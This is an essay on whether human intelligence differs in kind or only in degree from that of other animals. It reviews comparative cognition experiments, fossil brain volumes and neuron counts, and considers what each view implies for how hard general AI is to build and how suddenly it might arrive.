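# Is human intelligence different in kind from that of other animals, and what would that mean for building general AI?

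## The question and the human lineage in outline

In *Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental faculties of people and animals "do not differ in kind, although immensely in degree". A difference in kind means that one species has a mental mechanism another lacks, whereas a difference in degree means that it has a better version of something both share. Darwin thought an ape could plan to rob a garden or use a stone to crack a nut, but could not conceive of shaping the stone into a tool. His case rested on finding at least rudimentary forms of memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and even reason in animals, which natural selection could have built on. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached the idea of natural selection independently, disagreed at the time. He held that selection could only have given early people a brain a little better than an ape's.

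Researchers still disagree about whether human intelligence is different in kind, partly because they disagree about how big the gap is. In his lecture slides *why are we so odd?*, Derek Penn agrees with Darwin that the gap is enormous but rejects his conclusion that it is only a difference of degree. Penn also quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who denies that there is any mental gap between humans and apes.

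The experiments are compatible with both positions, because they record what an animal does and researchers must infer the mechanism behind it. In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, a review of the field, Laland and Seed (2021) point out that every test draws on many abilities at once. An animal may therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability under study.

Pigeons show how badly this can mislead. In a matching task, the bird sees a sample, say a circle, and must then peck whichever of two further shapes is the same. A bird that has learned the rule, rather than memorised the displays, should cope quickly with new shapes and colours. Chimpanzees and monkeys coped, but early studies of pigeons mostly found failure or weak evidence, which seemed to show that pigeons had no concept of sameness. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence”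 Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe two changes that experimenters made to the training. They made the birds peck the sample twenty times before the choices appeared, and they used three shapes instead of two, which raises the number of possible displays from four to twelve and makes memorising them a poor strategy. The pigeons then did about as well as monkeys. Colombo and Scarf deliberately leave humans out of their comparison, but the same doubt arises when an ape fails a task that a child passes.

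Claims of human uniqueness also have a poor record. Laland and Seed write that later research has shown every scientific attempt they know of to isolate what is unique about human cognition to be inflated. Planning for the future is a typical example. Western scrub-jays learned that one room never had food in it at breakfast time, and they stored more food there than in a room that usually did. This made it hard to maintain that only humans plan for the future, and the claim became narrower. In a later experiment, a reward could come out of either of two exits. Children from the age of three or four held a hand under each exit, but apes did not. Perhaps only humans can prepare for several possible futures, though Laland and Seed think the evidence for this is still limited. They conclude that no trait unique to humans explains human performance by itself. This is weaker than Darwin's claim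 because it leaves open that such a trait exists and contributes.

### Three meanings of "qualitatively unique"

Some of the disagreement is about words. A researcher who calls human intelligence qualitatively unique may mean that humans have a mechanism other animals lack, that they have crossed a threshold, or that they have achieved something other animals have not. One of these claims can be true without the others.

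Penn and his co-authors Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that most of human cognition resembles that of other animals, but that only humans have a general system for comparing relations with each other, a form of relational reasoning. For example, two identical cups stand in the relation "same", and so do two identical shoes. To notice that the two pairs are alike, one has to compare these relations, because the objects' appearance doesn't help. If Penn and his co-authors are right, a chimpanzee with a much better memory and endless patience would still lack this system.

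A threshold effect looks the same from outside but has a different cause. Suppose, to simplify, that comparing the cups with the shoes requires holding four objects in mind at once. An animal that can hold three will fail every time and one that can hold four may succeed, although both have the same sort of memory and differ only in how much it holds. Darwin left room for this when he suggested that self-consciousness and abstraction might be by-products of other, highly developed faculties. A species' failure on this task therefore does not show whether it lacks a mechanism that humans have or has the same mechanism with less capacity.

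Nobody disputes that humans are unique in what they achieve as a species. The human population and its geographical range are far out of line with the pattern for other vertebrates, as Laland and Seed note, and people control vast flows of energy and matter. A chimpanzee's tool kit, by contrast, has about twenty types of tool. But we can infer little about individual minds from human achievements, because people learned most of what they can do with tools from other people. When experimenters ask children to make a tool on their own, for instance by bending a wire into a hook, which a crow has done, the children do not seem to outperform the more flexible tool-using animals until they are eight or nine.

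### From the last common ancestor to *Homo sapiens*

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees is the most recent population from which both descend. It was not a chimpanzee, and the chimpanzee line has evolved for just as long as the human one. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. They assembled nearly complete genomes of six ape species and estimated the date from the stretches they could align reliably. Other estimates are older, such as the 7.43 million years given in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*. *Sahelanthropus*, from Chad, is the earliest candidate for a member of the human line. It is about 7 million years old, so by Yoo and colleagues' dates it lived before the human and chimpanzee lines split.

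*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) collects the volumes of fossil braincases, which closely approximate brain size. The selection below uses its averages, some of which come from very few skulls: one for *Sahelanthropus*, one for *Homo floresiensis* and four for *Australopithecus afarensis*. The dates for *Homo floresiensis* and the last Neanderthals come from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

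| Species | When it lived | Average brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 ml |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 ml |
| Fossils from Dmanisi, Georgia | about 1.9 million years ago | 640 ml |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | species known from about 1.9 million years ago | 959 ml |
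| *Homo naledi* | about 300,000 years ago | 512 ml |
| *Homo floresiensis* | about 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | 426 ml |
| Neanderthals | until about 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age fossils | from about 315,000 years ago | 1,499 ml |
| *Homo sapiens*, living people | today | 1,330 ml |

For roughly the first half of this history the brain stayed close to the size of an ape's, and most of the growth falls within the last three million years. Brain size does not track ability consistently. The first makers of stone tools lived before about 2.8 million years ago and, according to Tattersall and colleagues, still had brains close to the size of an ape's. Today's great apes cannot make such tools, but the skill appeared without a burst of brain growth. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre tall, made sophisticated tools with a brain hardly bigger than a chimpanzee's.

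Researchers dispute whether the growth was steady. Tattersall and colleagues call it episodic and irregular. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used 285 skulls to distinguish change within a species over its lifetime from differences between species, which earlier studies had often failed to separate. They allowed for body size and repeated each analysis a thousand times with different family trees, dates and body weights to account for uncertainty in all three. They found that relative brain size rose gradually within species, and faster in later ones, with no sign that the appearance of new species brought the increase. Their analysis is the more careful of the two, and it counts against the idea that bigger brains arrived in a few sudden steps. It cannot show that minds also changed gradually, because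 a skull preserves the volume of a brain but very little of its wiring.

Tattersall and colleagues think the human mind changed late and abruptly. They note that the average human brain has shrunk since the Ice Age, and infer that modern thinking departed from the long trend towards larger brains. They attribute the change to the invention of language by people whose brains were already capable of it. But speech leaves no fossils, and the date of its origin is contested.

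The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 315,000 years old, according to Reuters' *Fossils Found in Morocco May Be Close Homo Sapiens Ancestor* (2026). The same article reports on 773,000-year-old bones from a cave in Casablanca, which may be close to the population from which *Homo sapiens*, the Neanderthals and the Denisovans (an extinct Eurasian group) descended. The date when these lineages split is unsettled. Superinteressante's *Crânio de 1 milhão de anos pode recontar a história da espécie* reported on a digital reconstruction of a skull from Yunxian in China, then thought to be about a million years old. The researchers who described it assigned it to a relative of the Denisovans and concluded that the lineages began to split around 1.3 million years ago. In February 2026, Live Science's *Homo erectus skulls found in China are almost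 1.8 million years old* reported that another team had dated the Yunxian skulls to 1.77 million years ago and treated them as *Homo erectus*, which would make them older than the proposed split.

### The missing relatives

Several of the species in the table lived at the same time as *Homo sapiens* but are now extinct. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (an autapomorphy is a trait found in only one lineage), takes this to be the real reason why human and animal minds look so discontinuous. Psychologists can compare people with chimpanzees, but the intermediate species are gone. If Neanderthals, *Homo erectus* and the australopiths had survived, psychologists could give them all the same puzzles and see whether the scores rose gradually or jumped.

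Darwin had reasoned in the same way about walking. Gorillas move half upright and manage well, but if they and a few similar apes had died out, he wrote, people might have argued with apparent force that no four-legged animal could gradually become two-legged, because the intermediate forms would be too clumsy to survive.

Given this argument, the width of the gap between living species is a bad reason to believe in a difference in kind, but the argument is not a reason to believe in continuity. A new mechanism could still have appeared in one population somewhere in the missing part of the lineage, and extinction would have hidden it just as thoroughly as gradual change. Suddendorf is therefore cautious about what the unique traits are. He agrees with Penn and his co-authors that psychologists should try to establish which traits humans share with other animals, but he calls their reduction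 of the whole difference to one trait premature.

### Natural selection as a search, and what follows for AI

Natural selection amounts to a search through possible organisms. Offspring differ from their parents in small, heritable ways. Differences that help their bearers leave more descendants become more common, and the next generation varies around the new average. Selection has no target. It favours whatever reproduces better in present conditions, regardless of any benefit ten thousand generations later, and every form along the way has to survive and reproduce. Selection also can't easily improve one part in isolation. Tattersall and colleagues stress that genes commonly affect several traits at once, so improving one trait may worsen another, and that past environments often changed too fast for adaptation to keep up. An engineer has different constraints and can aim at intelligence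 directly, build a prototype that could not survive in the wild, and copy a component from an unrelated machine.

This contrast is one reason people who think about artificial intelligence are interested in human origins. They use "general AI" to mean, roughly, a system that matches or exceeds people in virtually all cognitive tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess or read X-rays. Because this definition concerns performance, a machine could meet it without sharing any mechanism with the human brain. A uniquely human mechanism would therefore matter to engineers only if a machine could not perform that well without it or an equivalent.

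Writers often confuse two inferences from the human case to AI. The first is about how hard general AI is to build. If humans have a mechanism that apes lack, a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities might still be far from general AI, because its makers would still have a discovery to make. If humans merely have more of what apes have, the remaining work is mostly to scale up what the machine already has. If culture made most of the difference, much depends on how well a machine can learn from what people have already worked out. The evolutionary argument, that engineers can build human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it, is also about difficulty.

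The other inference is about how suddenly general AI would arrive, meaning how much ability a small change in design would add. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but human technology is vastly more advanced. This may be a sign that modest improvements in a mind sometimes have very large effects. But *Homo sapiens* had existed for some 300,000 years before anyone built a steam engine, which suggests that much of the growth in technology came from changes outside the individual brain.

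Answering one question does not answer the other. A missing mechanism might take decades to find and then work almost at once. Enlarging a machine might be routine and still take it past a threshold nobody had predicted, or it might bring only a long series of small gains.

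## The view that humans have more capacity and no new faculty

The explanation closest to Darwin's is that people have much the same mental machinery as apes, only more of it. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), argue that a genetic change raised human information capacity, which they define as how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. In their account, the increase was global, improving memory, attention and learning together, along with everything that depends on them, from grammar to tool use. They stress the transfer between parts because a gain in, say, social reasoning helps little if its results can't reach memory and learning.

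In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says Darwin was right that humans differ from other animals in degree, but adds that "those differences in degree lead to differences in the kind". She means differences in what a mind can do, since in this theory humans and other animals have the same mechanism.

Cantlon and Piantadosi think the physical basis of humans' greater capacity is the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. That number depends on how many founder cells the embryo has and how long they produce neurons, which is longer in humans than in other primates. Natural selection could probably prolong this existing process more easily than it could produce a new circuit for grammar. Lancaster (2024) estimates in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* that humans have about 8 billion more cortical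 neurons than other great apes, or almost 3 million more for each hour of the roughly 112 days of production.

### The case against a single special adaptation

Cantlon and Piantadosi call the rival theories "silver bullets" because each explains human uniqueness by a single adaptation, such as an instinct for grammar or for understanding other minds. They object that an adaptation for grammar would not explain why people are also good at arithmetic and toolmaking, and that researchers tend to choose the ability they happen to study as the explanation. Children also have to learn most of what makes adults distinctive. A theory that proposes many adaptations could account for more abilities, but it would predict very little, because a theorist could add another adaptation for each new ability.

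These objections are not equally strong. If there are ten candidates for the one decisive adaptation, at least nine are wrong, but one may still be right. The objection about narrowness also barely applies to Penn and his co-authors, who intend their system for comparing relations to work for every subject.

A better argument is that memory confounds the experiments. People also outdo other primates on plain tests of memory and learning, which nobody would predict from an adaptation for grammar. A species could fail a test of grammar or analogy because its memory is poorer.

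Cantlon and Piantadosi predict that other species will have some success at every ability people have claimed is uniquely human, that humans will have a measurable advantage on basic tests, and that small increases in capacity will sometimes produce new abilities.

Animals often succeed at part of a task or at a simpler version of it. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned from others how to complete one or two stages of a puzzle box, but only children aged three or four completed all three stages. Animals mostly use one object on another and rarely use a tool to make a tool. Cantlon and Piantadosi interpret such results as limits on the number of steps or levels an animal can manage. But someone who thinks animals lack a mechanism that humans have can reply that the simpler tasks never required it, so partial success alone is weak evidence for either view. Experiments that vary training,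 symbols or memory load are more informative.

Humans have a large advantage on basic tests. In learning to pick the odd one out of three objects, chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent correct and monkeys 3,508, while children aged three to five needed 203 on average and six-year-olds 96. People learned to tell sequences apart with 90 per cent accuracy in 30 trials, and macaques in 400. When repeating a series of tapped locations, baboons were reliably above chance with three or four items and people with up to six. The gap is smaller in some tests. After a year's practice, chimpanzees were roughly as good as people at recalling the positions of five numerals shown for less than a second, though with six numerals chimpanzees scored 65 per cent and people 80.

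It is hard to know what these numbers measure. Children may work out the odd-one-out rule faster because they can put it into words, or because they have a way of representing relations that other animals lack. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that people compress information as they go, which lets them hold more and makes capacity difficult to compare between species. They have shown that humans are better at simple tasks, but they have no independent measure of the capacity they use to explain this.

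### How a change of amount can look like a change of kind

A simplified example, not a model of any real animal, shows how this could happen. Suppose an animal must hold k items in mind at once to solve a problem, and holds each one independently with probability p. It then holds all of them with probability p^k. Compare an animal with p = 0.9 to one with p = 0.6. With one item, the first succeeds 1.5 times as often. With four items, the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.13, a ratio of about five. With eight, they are 0.43 and 0.017, so the weaker animal succeeds about once in sixty attempts. An experimenter who gave it twenty attempts would probably conclude that the species couldn't do the task at all.

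Real memory is less simple than this, because people group items into chunks and may keep or lose a whole chunk together. Still, the illustration suggests how to distinguish the rival accounts. If capacity is the only difference, scores should fall gradually as the number of items rises, and the weaker animal should succeed when there are few enough items. If the animal lacks the mechanism, it should keep guessing no matter how few items there are.

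Cantlon and Piantadosi did their own analysis with a computer model that looks for rules in sequences by describing each sequence as a short program. For "abbabbabb", the program pairs two b's, puts an a in front and repeats the result three times. If the program is shorter than the sequence, the learner has found a pattern and can extend it; otherwise, it may as well memorise the sequence. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared the length of every possible sequence with that of the shortest program that produces it. For short sequences, the program was generally no shorter. Patterns became detectable only once the learner could hold more than four or five items, so even an ideal learner with less memory than that would find hardly any structure in the world.

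This neat result fits the baboons' limit of three or four tapped locations suspiciously well, but the exact threshold depends on which operations the modeller builds in, because they determine how short a program can be. More importantly, the model starts out with pairing, repetition, recursion (applying an operation to its own output) and logical operations, which are close to what some rivals say apes lack. Cantlon and Piantadosi have therefore shown that a small memory could hide these abilities in an ape, but not that apes have them.

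They also draw on the mathematics of computation. Computer scientists call a set of strings a regular language if a machine with a fixed number of memory states can recognise it. "Any number of ab's in a row" is regular, but "some number of a's followed by the same number of b's" is not, because the machine has to keep a count that has no upper limit. Human grammar seems to need more than regular patterns. According to a theorem from the 1960s, a machine whose memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of the input, can recognise only regular languages. More generally, the space hierarchy theorem shows that a machine whose memory grows faster with the input can solve problems that a machine with less memory cannot. Many other changes to the machine, such as adding a second memory tape, don't expand the set of problems it can solve.

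The theorems are sound, but the inference from them to apes is weak. They concern how memory grows as inputs get longer without limit, whereas a brain has a fixed size. Strictly speaking, a human brain is also a machine with a finite number of states, and doubling its size doesn't move it into another mathematical class. The memory threshold in the theorems is also far below what an animal has. For a string of a million symbols, log(log n) is only about 4, with logarithms to base 2. The theorems show that the amount of memory can in principle determine what sort of problem a system solves, but they don't show that chimpanzees and humans fall on opposite sides of any such threshold.

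The remaining evidence comes from neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numbers called parameters. Their performance improves with more data and more parameters, often smoothly. On some tasks, though, a network scores almost nothing until it has billions of parameters. Cantlon and Piantadosi add that in chess, speech recognition and computer vision, simpler programs with more computing power overtook programs into which experts had spent years building knowledge of the subject. They note that the importance of capacity here is debated. The illustration above gives one reason for caution about sudden jumps, because if a task takes eight correct steps and the examiner marks only the final answer, steady improvement at each step will look like a sudden jump.

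### Counting neurons

Until recently, nobody had good counts of the neurons in large brains. The main difficulty is that neurons are much denser in some places than in others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a counting method with Roberto Lent that avoids this problem. *All brains are made of this* describes how a researcher dissolves a piece of preserved brain in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Stirring spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, so the researcher can estimate the total by counting the nuclei in a few drops under a microscope. An antibody then marks the nuclei that came from neurons.

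The results explain why animals with bigger brains aren't always cleverer. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times the human total. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that plays a large part in controlling movement. The table gives the group's main figures. Those for the elephant's cortex and the apes' whole brains are rounded from the group's comparisons.

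| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about 30 billion | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5 to 6 billion |
| Minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

Humans rank first only in the column for the cortex. That column is a reasonable one to use, since the cortex does much of the work of reasoning. But Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, cites evidence that the cerebellum also matters for thought, so ranking species by the cortex alone may be misleading.

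Herculano-Houzel's best-known claim is that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. In most mammals, neurons become sparser as the cortex grows. A species with ten times as many cortical neurons as another has a cortex about 38 times as heavy, according to the formula in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025). In primates the density hardly falls, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons is only about 12 times as heavy. Humans fit the primate rule. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) describes the human brain as not extraordinary among primates except in its total number of neurons, which human ancestors may have reached by overcoming an energy shortage that limits other apes.

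This broadly supports Cantlon and Piantadosi but corrects one detail. They often write that the human cortex became denser. According to Lancaster's review, the number of neurons increased, but their density is ordinary for a primate.

Estimates of the number of neurons in the human brain are uncertain, including the well-known figure of 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces that figure to four men's brains, which support only an average between 73 and 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Within each study, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others.

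That spread poses a problem for a theory based on a doubling. In the study with the lowest counts, people had between 7.2 and 14.4 billion cortical neurons, so those at the bottom had about as many as a gorilla, yet nobody supposes their minds were like a gorilla's. Measurement error may account for some of the spread, and Cantlon and Piantadosi explicitly make no claim about differences between people. Even so, capacity must depend on more than the number of neurons.

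The doubling is probably not the only difference. Lancaster reports that human neurons have longer and more branched dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, than chimpanzee neurons in every cortical area examined, with about four times as many contact points per neuron. This is still a difference in amount, and it may matter more than the doubling. It also makes "capacity" less precise, because changing a circuit's wiring can change what the circuit does.

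Researchers also disagree about whether the increase was global. Levy (2023), in *The prefrontal cortex*, also sees continuity between monkeys and people, but he connects humans' greater working memory and abstraction with growth at the very front of the brain. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that the front grows most when the brain produces neurons for longer, and that its expansion continues a trend that began in an ancestor shared with other apes. If so, general growth would produce a large frontal region without any selection for a frontal ability.

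### Whales and small-brained humans

If the number of cortical neurons determines intelligence, no animal should have far more of them than people and far less ability. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, seemed to have found such an animal. They estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has over 37 billion neurons in its neocortex (the main part of the cortex), more than any other mammal studied until then, including humans. They used stereology, in which researchers count cells in tiny sampling frames on thin slices of brain and scale up the counts to estimate the total.

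Herculano-Houzel's group suspected that the samples were too small. In *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014), the group had studied the brains of pigs, antelopes and related hoofed mammals. Because whales descend from relatives of these animals, the group predicted that whale cortices would hold few neurons for their size. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues then dissolved half the brain of a minke whale. An earlier stereological study had estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the species, but Avelino-de-Souza's team found 3.2 billion, close to the 3.4 billion expected for a non-primate with a cortex of that weight.

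They attribute this to the earlier researchers having sampled only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, or less than one per frame. The two studies roughly agree about the other brain cells, which are far more numerous in whales and so harder to miss. This is good evidence that the new method didn't simply lose cells.

The lower count is much more credible for the minke whale, but the question is still open for dolphins. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues studied only one animal, a filter-feeding whale, and calculated their estimate of about 5 billion cortical neurons for the killer whale from brain weight. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (2019) reports high densities for several toothed whales. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that its averages treat every layer of cortex alike, although the outermost is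 thick and sparse. In the bottlenose dolphin, the second layer is about twelve times as dense as the outermost, so the weighting greatly affects the result. Settling the question requires dissolving a pilot whale's brain and counting the neurons. If the count were near 37 billion, the claim that the number of cortical neurons is the best predictor of ability would be in serious doubt, as Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues accept.

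Extinct humans present the opposite problem, above all *Homo floresiensis*, which had an ape-sized brain but made tools unlike any that living apes make. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues list a formula that estimates a primate's cortical neurons from the weight of its brain. If we count a millilitre as a gram, the formula gives *Homo floresiensis* about 8 billion, much the same as a chimpanzee and roughly a third of its estimate for living people. It gives *Homo naledi* about 9 billion. The formula overestimates the measured human number, so its results are useful only for comparison.

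A defender of the capacity theory has two replies. The toolmakers may have learned techniques that larger-brained ancestors had invented, in which case making the tools took less capacity than inventing them. Or their neurons may have been more densely packed or more richly connected than a chimpanzee's, so capacity fell less than brain volume. Both replies are plausible, but fossils can't confirm the second, and anyone who accepts it can no longer treat braincase growth as evidence that capacity grew in proportion.

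### What the theory suggests for AI

If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, scaling up a machine with something like an ape's abilities could be enough to reach general AI. At some size, the machine might do things that smaller versions showed no sign of doing, so its abilities would be hard to predict from theirs.

Human evolution is weaker evidence than it seems that larger networks will succeed. Cantlon and Piantadosi use the success of large neural networks as evidence for their theory of human evolution, so anyone who then cites the theory as evidence for larger networks is partly counting the same evidence twice. It is also unclear what an engineer should enlarge. A network's parameter count measures how much it can store, but capacity in Cantlon and Piantadosi's sense includes how fast information moves between parts. Brains need a lot of wiring to move information. Hofman calculates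 that white matter, the long-distance wiring, rises from 9 per cent of brain volume in the smallest monkeys to about 35 per cent in people, and that brains would stop improving at two to three times the present human size. Communication also constrains machines, but in different ways, so his calculation doesn't show where their growth would stop.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a different lesson from brain size in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He expected the practice of training ever larger models on ever more text to end, because there is only one internet. He then showed a graph of brain weight against body weight in mammals, with both axes logarithmic. Most mammals lie along one line, and the hominids, humans and their extinct relatives, lie along a steeper one. Sutskever took this to mean that biology had once found a different way to scale, and that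 AI researchers might find one too.

This is a fair argument that the present trend need not be the only possible one, but it is a poor guide to what happened in human evolution. The slope is steep largely because hominid bodies grew so much less than their brains. If brains triple while bodies grow by half, the line between the two points has a slope of 2.7, whatever the brains can do. Brain size relative to body size is also a bad predictor of ability, and *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (2022) gives the comparison of capuchin monkeys with gorillas as an example. A computer program has no body, so nothing in AI corresponds to body size on the horizontal axis.

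Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts suggest that the origin of primates is a better precedent than the steep hominid line, which reflects bigger brains that follow the ordinary primate rule. The rule itself changed with the first primates, whose cortex could gain neurons without becoming much sparser. Each extra gram of brain therefore added more neurons, much as Sutskever hopes a new method will get more from each extra unit of computing. But all monkeys inherited the same advantage, and tens of millions of years passed before one branch of the primates evolved a brain of human size.

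## The view that humans gained a new kind of representation

In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue that only humans represent relations in the form that analogy, grammar and explanation require. A better memory would let an ape hold more of what it can already represent, but they argue that this would never give it a human mind.

Penn and colleagues describe this form by comparing the mind to a physical symbol system, a concept from early AI research. Such a system has discrete symbols, joins them into structures in which each symbol keeps its identity, and follows rules that depend only on the structure. From "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C", it can derive "A is larger than C" without any information about what the letters stand for. It also keeps roles separate from what fills them. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" involve the same people and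 the same relation, and differ only in who has which role. Penn and colleagues doubt that any brain literally works like this, but they think the human brain comes much closer to it than any other.

An animal can see that two cups look alike or that one branch is thicker than another. These relations are perceptual, whereas a role-based relation depends on the part each thing plays. Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the bird looks nothing like the dog. The pairs match because each consists of an occupant and its home. Roles can also define categories. A baboon might recognise mothers by their sex and behaviour towards infants, but Penn and colleagues know of no evidence that any animal understands how "mother of" is related to "grandmother of".

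Penn and colleagues hypothesise that animals learn about perceptual relations and use what they learn flexibly, but that only humans reinterpret those relations in terms of roles and then compare one relation with another. This would also explain why people think about things nobody can see, such as gravity or another person's beliefs. Very different events can have the same hidden cause, and recognising this requires noticing a similarity between the relations involved in each event. Penn and colleagues find the same shortfall in animals' reasoning about space, tools, rank and other minds. They think it unlikely that humans evolved a separate solution for each, so they propose a single system that supports all these abilities. They consider this system necessary but not sufficient for language and for understanding other minds.

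Their position is less absolute than their title suggests. They accept that the system evolved gradually and that all biological differences are ultimately matters of degree. Still, they hold that some features of a symbol system, including the separation of roles from fillers, appear to be missing entirely from other animals, which would make the difference one of kind.

### The relational match-to-sample task

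The best-known test of whether animals can compare relations is a harder version of the matching task that pigeons eventually learned. For example, a screen might show a sample of two identical stars, followed by a pair of identical squares and a pair made up of a circle and a triangle. The animal gets food if it touches the squares. Neither pair contains a star, so the animal can't find the answer by looking for a familiar shape. The squares are correct because they have the same relation to each other as the stars do. On the next trial the sample might be a moon and a cross, and the animal must choose a mismatched pair over an identical one. Once it does this reliably, the experimenter introduces new shapes to rule out memorised answers.

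Many researchers have treated success as a simple form of analogy. Penn and colleagues object that an animal could succeed without comparing relations, by estimating how varied the sample is and choosing the display that is about as varied. This reduces each relation to a single quantity, so the animal does not need to know which object stood in what relation to which.

One measure of variety is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the display that each kind of object makes up. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits, and sixteen different icons have 4 bits. If the experimenter cuts the sample to two icons, "same" displays stay at 0 bits but "different" displays fall to 1 bit, which makes them much harder to tell from "same" displays. An animal that relies on variety should then keep succeeding on "same" trials and start failing on "different" trials.

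Penn and colleagues cite an experiment that found this. Two baboons and two people learned the task with sixteen icons and transferred it to new ones. When the sample had only two icons, the baboons fell to chance on "different" trials but did as well as before on "same" trials, while the change hardly affected the people. The experiment tested only two baboons, but their uneven results are hard to explain if they were using a general concept of sameness.

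The argument is weaker for apes. Chimpanzees with some training in symbols have passed the task with only pairs of objects, and so have three orangutans and a gorilla without such training. Penn and colleagues answer that apes may be more sensitive to small differences in variety. But two objects have no variety exactly when they are the same, so an ape would make the same choices whether it used the shortcut or the concept. Penn and colleagues also say the task could never show that an animal has an abstract concept of sameness. If so, an ape's success can't refute their hypothesis, and they need other evidence to support it.

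Some of that evidence comes from testing whether baboons could transfer what they had learned to a new task. The baboons first learned to judge whether objects looked the same, and to sort objects into food and non-food. They then had to treat two objects as "same" if both were food or both were not. They needed an average of 14,576 further trials to judge new pairs correctly 80 per cent of the time. An animal with a general concept of sameness should have needed far fewer.

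The strongest apparent counterexample is Sarah, a chimpanzee who judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a tin opener. No other animal has repeated this, and Sarah had handled many of the objects before. In later tests with geometric shapes, she turned out to be counting how many features changed within each pair, regardless of which features they were. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading, because both were two changes.

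### How much the failures prove

Penn and colleagues think there is positive evidence that animals lack role-based reasoning, not just a lack of evidence that they have it. The trap-tube experiments are one of their main examples. Food lies in a clear tube with a hole in its floor, and the animal has to push the food out with a stick without dropping it into the hole. One of four capuchin monkeys learned to do this, after about 90 trials. When the experimenters turned the tube over, so that the hole was on top and harmless, the monkey kept avoiding it. Three of seven chimpanzees learned the first version as adults, and none treated the harmless hole differently. Children aged three solve the first version within a few trials.

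The slow learning is informative, but the second result is weaker evidence than it seems. An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole, so even one that understood the tube would have little reason to change a habit that worked.

An experiment with wild baboons provides better evidence. Researchers played recordings imitating a fight in which a lower-ranking female defeated a higher-ranking one. Baboons looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when the two females came from different families than when they were relatives. The researchers concluded that baboons organise their companions into a hierarchy of families and individuals. Penn and colleagues point out that the baboons looked no longer when the two females were far apart in rank than when they were close. If baboons had one ranking of the whole troop in mind, an upset between distant ranks should have surprised them more.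 Perhaps they had only learned that fights between families cause more trouble.

The journal published the article with commentaries, in which several authors criticised the evidence. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton, who study crows and jays, complained that nobody had given adult humans the same tests under the same conditions, without verbal instructions. They also defended a rook called Guillem. Seven rooks had learned to pull food away from a working trap in a tube with two traps, and the experimenters then gave them two new versions in which the familiar visual cues no longer helped. Guillem made no errors on one and was right 90 per cent of the time on the other. Penn and colleagues emphasise that the other six failed, and that no rook passed a follow-up. One genuine success would still matter more than six failures if the claim is that a species lacks a mechanism altogether, but it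 is hard to know whether Guillem's success was genuine.

R. Allen Gardner, who had raised chimpanzees in a home and taught them signs, blamed the testing conditions. Experimenters in full view can unintentionally give away the answer. In an early case, a zoo chimpanzee called Basso seemed to do arithmetic, but she was picking the number card her trainer looked at. Gardner added that it is unfair to compare caged chimpanzees with children from ordinary homes. Both problems could exaggerate the gap between species, although neither easily explains why baboons failed only on "different" trials.

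Other commentators accepted the gap but questioned the explanation. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued that the hypothesis merely redescribes the gap. Saying that animals can't reason about roles because they can't represent roles doesn't explain much. The linguist Derek Bickerton made the same complaint and asked when the new ability evolved, what it was for, and why no related species has it. He thought words gave the brain its first units suitable for this sort of reasoning. Others noted that three-year-olds choose at random on the two-object matching task but do much better if an adult names the relation. Children that age presumably have whatever machinery humans are born with, so that machinery alone can't be enough.

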